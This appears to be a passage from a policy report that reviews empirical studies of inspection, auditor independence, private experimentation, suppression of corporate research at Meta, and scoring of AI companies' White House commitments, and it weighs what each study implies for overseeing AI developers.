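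In 1983, the office that supervised savings and loan associations in Texas and four neighbouring states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Most of the supervisory staff didn't want to go, and only 11 of 48 moved. The rules stayed the same, but for a while far fewer people were checking whether the associations followed them. Kandrac and Schlusche compared the associations in those states with similar ones supervised from elsewhere.

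In the study, institutions that had lost their supervisors took more risks. They grew faster, moved into riskier property investments, failed more often and cost more to clean up. The supervisors' office had moved for reasons unrelated to how those institutions were behaving, so the study is fairly good evidence that examination had been restraining them.

The main uncertainty comes from oil and property prices in Texas, which rose and then collapsed in the same period. Careful comparisons can reduce this problem but not remove it. The study also covers only one relocation, so if another event hit the same district at the same time, a larger sample of institutions wouldn't reveal it.

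Bank owners and AI developers have reasonably similar incentives. Under deposit insurance, bank owners kept the profits if a gamble succeeded, while the government bore much of the loss if it failed. An AI developer similarly can't lose more than it is worth, however much harm it does. But bank examiners have accounts, loan files and decades of experience of how banks fail, and they can order a bank to change course. The study tests the effect of all of these together, so it is much weaker evidence for the value of an evaluator who can look at an AI developer's files but can't require anything.

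### Who chooses and pays the inspector

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting industrial plants must hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator. For years each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. About half carried on as before. For the others, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

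1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent other technicians to repeat a sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than character.

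Plants with the new auditors also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. The standard error was around 0.1, so the reduction was probably real but its size is uncertain. Most of it came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The Gujarat experiment is probably the most useful study for designing oversight of AI developers, because it changed the terms of inspection but not the legal limits. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer choose and pay its examiners, much as Gujarat's plants did before the experiment. A public body could instead collect fees from every developer, assign the examiners and have a second team repeat part of the work.

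But the experiment can't show how much each change contributed, so copying only the cheapest would be risky. Smoke is also much easier to re-check than conduct. A second technician can measure the same chimney, and a second evaluator could run the same 200 attacks on Tamarack's monitor, but nobody can repeat the chief executive's telephone call to see whether he listened.

State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered American banks on a fixed schedule that the banks don't choose, so researchers can compare how the examiners apply the same rules to the same bank. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues (2014) found in *Inconsistent Regulators* that federal examiners downgraded banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also failed more often in states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones.

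State examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and differences in resources played some part. The study found no support for the explanation that the prospect of jobs at the banks influenced examiners. Similarly, a government that hopes an AI developer will build data centres in its region may accept explanations that a more distant regulator would reject, even if nobody at the agency wants a job with the developer.

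The study compares two kinds of examiner who visit banks. It doesn't isolate the effect of working inside the same company for years, which is the worry about embedded evaluators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear plants and generally moves them after seven years at most, partly to keep them objective. A developer could easily copy this sensible precaution, but the rule's existence isn't evidence that it prevents capture.

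### Better work behind a curtain

Observation can also make honest people less productive. In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein studied one of the world's largest mobile phone factories, in southern China, where managers could see across an open floor. He first placed students on the production lines as ordinary workers. The students learned that their colleagues had worked out faster ways to assemble the phones but went back to the official method whenever a manager came near, because hiding an improvement was less trouble than explaining it.

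Bernstein then had curtains put around four randomly chosen production lines and compared their output with that of the uncurtained lines for about five months. The curtained lines produced roughly 10% to 15% more. Workers behind the curtains could still see one another, so they could share improvements and correct mistakes without performing for an audience.

Only a few lines got curtains, all in one factory, and the workers there may have tried harder because they knew they had been singled out. But the result fits what the students had seen, which makes it more convincing than the numbers alone.

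This experiment is limited as a general argument for leaving workers alone, though people sometimes cite it as one. The managers could still count the phones and test them for defects, so they lost sight only of how the workers made them. A bad method would have shown up quickly in the output, unlike a careless decision to release an AI model. The workers were also hiding improvements, not misconduct, from their own managers.

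The experiment supports giving safety staff some unobserved time to think. Tamarack's testers might try more unusual attacks if no one counted their failures, and might help each other more readily. The company could leave that early work unobserved and still require a full record of the final tests. Bernstein's result gives much less reason to shield the chief executive's decision to ignore those tests.

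### Meta's research after the leaks

Companies can avoid embarrassing records by not producing them. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), gave journalists and officials thousands of internal documents, including the company's research into how Instagram affected teenagers. Critics then used that research against the company. Other technology companies could easily have concluded that it was safer not to do such research.

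In September 2025, current and former Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their allegation that, soon after the leaks, the company had tightened its rules for research on sensitive subjects such as children and harassment. They said Meta had suggested that researchers involve lawyers, so that legal privilege would protect their communications, or write up findings more vaguely. Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, said his boss had ordered the deletion of an interview in which a German teenager described adults sexually propositioning his younger brother in virtual reality.

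Meta rejected this account, saying that critics had combined a few examples to fit a false story. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual-reality division alone since the start of 2022. It also said that privacy rules require companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without verified parental consent.

The figure of 180 studies is good evidence that Meta did not completely ban sensitive research. It shows much less about which questions Meta rejected or whether lawyers softened the answers. To judge those, an outsider would need a list of the proposals staff made, including those for studies that never started, and the drafts from before and after legal review.

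The District of Columbia is suing Meta over harm to young users and asked for messages that the company said were privileged. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the District's Superior Court ruled that privilege did not protect some of them. She found enough grounds to believe that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to hold back or alter findings about teenagers to limit the company's liability. Meta said that these were routine, appropriate discussions between lawyers and their client, and that no one had deleted or destroyed research findings.

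Her ruling decided who could see the messages. It supports the employees' claim that lawyers were influencing research, but it is not a final judgment that Meta broke the law.

It also doesn't establish that the leaks caused the change, since no one can observe how Meta would have acted without them. Plaintiffs in separate litigation allege that Meta abandoned an inconvenient study in 2020, a year before Haugen's disclosures. Early results suggested that people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. If the plaintiffs are right, Meta was wary of its own findings before the leaks. Lawsuits over young people's mental health also multiplied after 2021, and they would have made lawyers more cautious even without the leaks.

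Still, the documents are a warning to AI developers and their overseers. An AI company that expects prosecutors and journalists to quote its risk assessments may commission fewer of them, or have a lawyer write the conclusions. A law requiring certain tests would make this harder. Confidential inspection might also worry companies less than a leak of everything at once, although a court could still order them to hand over the inspected documents later.

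### Scores for promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary public commitments to the White House on subjects such as outside testing and security. Nine others joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on how well they met the eight commitments.

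OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure what companies have disclosed, not what they do. A company that guarded its weights carefully but didn't disclose how would score zero on that commitment. Another could raise its score by publishing an existing policy without changing its behavior.

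They also don't show whether making a public promise changed anything. Suppose the signatories average 53 points today. If they would have scored 50 without signing, the promise added 3 points, and if they would have scored 20, it added 33, but we can't tell which from the average alone.

A better study would score the signatories before and after they signed, and do the same for similar companies that never signed. If the signatories rose from 30 to 53 and the others from 30 to 48, most of the improvement would have happened anyway, and the promise could account for at most about 5 points. Even those 5 points might not be due to the promise, since a company that already plans to improve has less to lose by promising to.

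Anthropic's revisions after METR's reviews are in some ways better evidence of influence, because readers can see what METR objected to and what Anthropic changed. But Anthropic changed only the wording of reports, and nobody has shown that a release went differently as a result.

### Matching the studies to the mechanisms

Three of the studies used random assignment, of the web pages in Vietnam, the auditors in Gujarat and the curtains in China. The studies of the Federal Reserve and of savings and loans rely on events the researchers didn't control, and the evidence on Meta and the White House commitments has no comparison group.

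| Study or evidence | Mechanism it tests | What it found | Main difficulty in applying it to AI executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meade and Stasavage | Conformity when outsiders will read a debate | Less voiced disagreement with the chairman | Other things changed over the same period |
| Hansen and colleagues | Preparation and conformity among people with reputations to make | More use of data, fewer questions | Effects fall mainly on newcomers, not on whoever decides |
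| Malesky and colleagues | Publicity when superiors control careers | No clear average effect; more caution where internet access was high | One-party politics, and few well-connected provinces |
| Kandrac and Schlusche | Restraint through inspection | More risk-taking and failures after examiners left | Bank supervisors could also order changes |
| Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues | Auditors' independence, with re-checks | More truthful reports, less pollution | Emissions are easier to re-measure than conduct |
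| Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues | Differences in leniency between overseers | Federal examiners downgraded banks nearly twice as often | Doesn't isolate the effect of working inside one company |
| Bernstein | Experimentation in private | Output rose by about 10% to 15% | Managers could still check the phones |
| Employees' documents and the court ruling on Meta | Avoidance of damaging records | Signs that lawyers limited or altered research | Disputed facts, and no comparison company |
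| Wang, Huang and colleagues | None directly; it measures disclosed compliance with public promises | An average score of a little over half | No earlier scores and no companies that didn't sign |
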